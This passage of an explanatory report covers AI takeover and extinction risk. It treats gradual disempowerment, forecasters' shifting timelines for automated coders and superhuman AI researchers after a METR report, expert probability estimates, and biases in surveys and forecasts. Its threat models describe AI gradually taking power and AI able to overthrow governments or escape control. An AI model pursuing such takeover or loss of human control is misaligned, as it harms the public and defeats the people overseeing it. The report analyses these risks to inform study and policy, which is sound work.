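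Gradual disempowerment gives governments more time than the *AI 2027* scenario does, but they may never face an obvious emergency. Power might pass to AI through thousands of reasonable decisions to let a machine do one more job, without a leaked memo or committee vote. A fast takeoff could compress the same process into a few years. The race ending in *AI 2027* is similar, because people willingly hand over most of their power before the AI uses force.

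Solving alignment wouldn't be enough to prevent it. An AI that faithfully obeyed its owner could still help that owner outcompete businesses run by people, and other owners would feel pressure to do the same. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this. A government that paused AI research to make the technology safe would still have to decide which jobs and powers to reserve for people, even where machines could do better.

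## Forecasts and expert surveys

Estimates of how likely these outcomes are come mainly from forecasters, who publish dates and revise them, and from surveys of AI researchers. Many forecasters moved their dates earlier during 2026, especially after METR published its findings about Anthropic in November. Survey results have changed less, partly because the largest surveys are two or three years old.

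### How one group's dates moved

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median forecasts were later. By the end of 2025 they had pushed their forecasts later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again in steps. The table shows their medians for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

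| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo had also estimated that an automated coder would need a horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he cut this to one year.

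That change exposed a weakness in the method, because nobody knows which time horizon would amount to full automation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or until May 2028.

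All three methods gave similar dates, but the forecasters remained very uncertain. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. They also assumed that companies would develop AI as fast as was technically possible, so if the dates pass because governments or companies slowed AI down, that won't show that the forecasts were wrong.

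### The update of November 2026

Less than three months later, the group revised its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, had given the SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update's estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, depending on the author.

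METR's report was the biggest reason. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that roughly 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Their model has many uncertain inputs, so they run it many times with different values, and each run produces a different history of AI progress. This time they kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for the SAR in those runs was February 2027.

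They compared this result with simpler methods:

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Model filtered on the 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each index point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the rise in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
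| Extending staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods use data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent. If the company's progress in 2026 was unusually fast, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

The filtered model may also predict progress that is too fast. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Filtering treats this surprise as evidence that the model's most aggressive inputs were right, and runs with those inputs predict fast progress afterwards. The surprise could instead mean that the model itself is wrong. If part of the acceleration was a one-off jump, as dprkay's reading of METR's graph allows, the filtered runs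 overestimate progress over the next few months. When the group also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the forecast dates moved later.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake in its inputs and its structure but reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their final forecast therefore depends partly on how much they trusted a model that had just failed, and they sensibly didn't adopt its date of February 2027 unchanged.

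### Other forecasts after METR's report

In September, before METR published, Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In November he gave a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow the government could exist within the next year, and about a 10% chance of an actual takeover in that time. He also saw a 50% chance that things would eventually end disastrously if companies pressed ahead as fast as they could (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

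Christiano doubts that any single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, notes that Christiano also stresses how uncertain the timelines are.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent a year and a half arguing that AI's poor ability to learn on the job limits its usefulness. He still thinks so, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he defends his new expectation of superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility, but he also thinks many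 of the revisions were overdue, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their progress. He thinks humanity could pass the point of no return in 2027 but probably won't, and he argues that a good plan must work whether or not superintelligence arrives that year.

Ege Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040. He told Patel that he expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades even if the technology advances quickly.

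The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli first published an explainer that largely agreed with METR, then had second thoughts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, not how hard it is to get from a SAR to an AI that beats experts in every field. That step may need data from the outside world, which takes time to collect. He also suspects that Anthropic had more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but that does not rule out the extra experiment chips. If they explain part of the acceleration, the 1.7 figure is too high.

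Ramez Naam, another sceptic, compares the forecasts with data OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he calculates that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its real work at 80% reliability, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the horizons in *AI 2027*, both ratios exceed 110.

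Much of this gap comes from the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* finds that AI's time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that a computer can check easily as on METR's tasks, but only a half to a third as long on random tasks inside AI companies. A takeoff could start with a lot of easily checked work, so Naam's figures don't rule one out. But they are a good reason to doubt any predicted date for full automation that is based on a single benchmark trend.

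### What researchers say about an intelligence explosion

The most direct survey question about a fast takeoff dates from 2016, when AI Impacts asked researchers about the argument that once AI does nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about an even chance, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

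Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The researchers disagreed about when it might happen and what governments should do, though almost all favoured more transparency.

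The 25 interviewees are not a representative sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom had written about self-improving AI or came through the interviewers' contacts. The study is better evidence of why informed people disagree than of how many hold each view.

A newer survey, which Digital Journal reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), found that more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This is a policy preference, and someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance could still hold it.

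*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that most respondents expect AI with roughly human-level general ability within a few years and superintelligence soon after. If officials respond too slowly, it may not be because they were unaware of the danger.

### What each percentage refers to

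The most quoted figure for extinction comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 1,321 who answered a question about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

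That question combines extinction with a future in which people survive but lose power for good. In its 2022 tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction alone. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction this century was roughly 3%, the figure cited in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave about 0.4%.

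Individual researchers often give higher figures. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called his own estimate "ridiculously high". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two much larger estimates, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives Amodei's. These estimates cover such different events and deadlines that ranking people by their percentages would be misleading.

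| Who | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 (median) | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.4% |
| Neel Nanda | Extinction | No date | At least 10% |
| Dario Amodei | A catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | No date | 10–25% |
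| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | Within a year | About 10% |
| Paul Christiano | Disaster, if companies go as fast as they can | No date | 50% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% |

### Few people have estimated the chance of oligarchy

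None of these questions is about lasting rule by a small group that controls AI. The phrase "disempowerment of the human species" in the extinction question suggests that no humans are in charge. Someone who expects a dictatorship run by people could therefore reasonably answer zero, even though most people would be disempowered.

In the 2023 survey, 73% of respondents thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, but they weren't asked how likely this was. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed raised concentrated power as one of their main worries, also without giving probabilities.

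Saeri and colleagues came closest to an estimate. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts saw a more than 10% chance that centralised power would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps against it. The outcomes counted as catastrophes included "authoritarian lock-in".

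So was a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost in 2005. An expert who expected a technology monopoly to do that much economic damage, but expected no dictatorship, could have given the same answer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to imagine, and that authoritarian lock-in might belong with far larger disasters. The study is evidence that experts take concentrated power seriously, but its results can't be converted into a probability of oligarchy.

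Officials who compare risks by their published probabilities have several estimates for extinction and none for oligarchy. They may therefore neglect oligarchy when they consider measures that reduce one risk and increase the other, such as merging AI projects.

### How wording, selection and shared sources affect the answers

Small changes in a question can shift the forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when every occupation could be fully automated, and that forecast reached 50% only in 2116. An AI that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap makes little sense.

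The extinction questions had a similar problem. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that people's inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 10%, twice the median for AI causing it in any way. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, as the invasion of Poland did for the forecasters in 1982.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human survival. When University College London researchers asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, they found "a very different story" from the usual focus on existential threats, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* In the same mid-2024 survey, 54% saw more benefits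 than risks in AI and only 9% saw more risks, Tech Brew (2025) reports. These results are compatible with the 5% median, because a person can expect AI to be good on balance, worry mostly about misinformation and still think there is a 1-in-20 chance of disaster.

The answer options in a survey also affect its results. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five surveys of the US public and finds that many people choose a middle option when there is one, as 37% did in a Pew survey. Still, more respondents were negative than positive in all five surveys, which suggests asking a question in several ways and trusting only the results that hold across all of them.

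Who answers can affect the results even more than how the question is worded. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered nearly the same extinction question as the researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend such events tend to be worried already. Among 59 leaders in AI safety and related work who answered a similar question in February 2026, the median was 25%. They know more about the subject than most people, but many chose their careers because they thought the risk was high.

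An open letter is an extreme case of selection, because people who disagree with it don't sign. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. The number of signatures shows that the worry is common among insiders, but nobody knows how many of their colleagues read the letter and disagreed.

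The 2023 survey was less vulnerable to this because AI Impacts contacted researchers from a fixed list of conferences and journals. Still, only about 15% answered. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that people have underestimated the method, partly because early descriptions were too short.

Agreement between forecasters can also be misleading when they all rely on the same evidence. The AI Futures Project, Mowshowitz and many others revised their dates within weeks of METR's report. If METR's estimate is too high, many of those revisions will be wrong for the same reason, so ten of them shouldn't count as ten independent pieces of evidence. Language models are an even clearer example. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers gave models the 2023 question word for word. The models had learned from human writing about AI risk, including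 the surveys themselves, so their answer adds almost nothing to what people had already said.

### Who has predicted AI progress well

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including many from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

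Todd, who is on the panel, also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to handle three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof.

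The errors went in both directions. Todd overestimated AI companies' revenue, though the result may still fall within his range. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now. This fits a pattern of the technology advancing faster than people expect while the economy changes slowly.

*AI 2027* did well by this standard. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this to about 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%. After METR's report, the group calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both results can be right, because the first covers many things, including test scores and revenue, while the second covers only how much AI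 speeds up research.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, seems to contradict Todd. By September 2026, the site had settled five famous predictions and found that four had failed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site deliberately picks the loudest claims, but its list shows that some people did expect too much.

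One of the four failures also fits Todd's rule of thumb that when company leaders promise something in six months, it takes six to 18. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. His company, Anthropic, reported passing that level in September 2026, 18 months later. Anthropic's next big prediction, "powerful AI" by early 2027, is nearly due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considered it unlikely.

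### Why good forecasts of progress say little about extinction

Forecasters who underestimated progress on FrontierMath probably also expected a takeoff too late. The recent forecasting record is therefore a good reason to predict earlier dates for AI capabilities and to give less weight to superforecasters who doubted that AI would advance quickly. It is much weaker evidence about what happens after superintelligence arrives.

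Scoring forecasts of AI progress can't show who is right about extinction when the forecasters agree about progress. Suppose two people both see a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2030, but one thinks it would then have a 5% chance of killing everyone and the other thinks 60%. Their overall estimates of extinction risk are 2.5% and 30%, yet they could agree about every benchmark, revenue figure and release date before superintelligence arrived.

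Predicting a test score mostly means deciding how far a trend will continue, while predicting extinction requires judging what goals an AI will have, whether people will notice, how governments will react and whether an AI in control would want people dead. When the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the short-term questions from its 2022 tournament, it found little relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk.

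Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong. Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, and people who predict benchmark scores can check theirs every few months. Nobody can learn this way from human extinction, because it hasn't happened and no one would survive it. Each year of survival is weak evidence against very high short-term estimates, such as Williams's 70% within three years, but almost no evidence against an estimate of 5% over a century.

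Questions about the intermediate steps would be more useful. Forecasters could estimate whether a company will lose control of an AI for more than a month, whether a government will stop a training run, or whether a leader will use AI to ignore a court ruling. These questions can be answered within a few years, and the last would begin to address the lack of forecasts about oligarchy.
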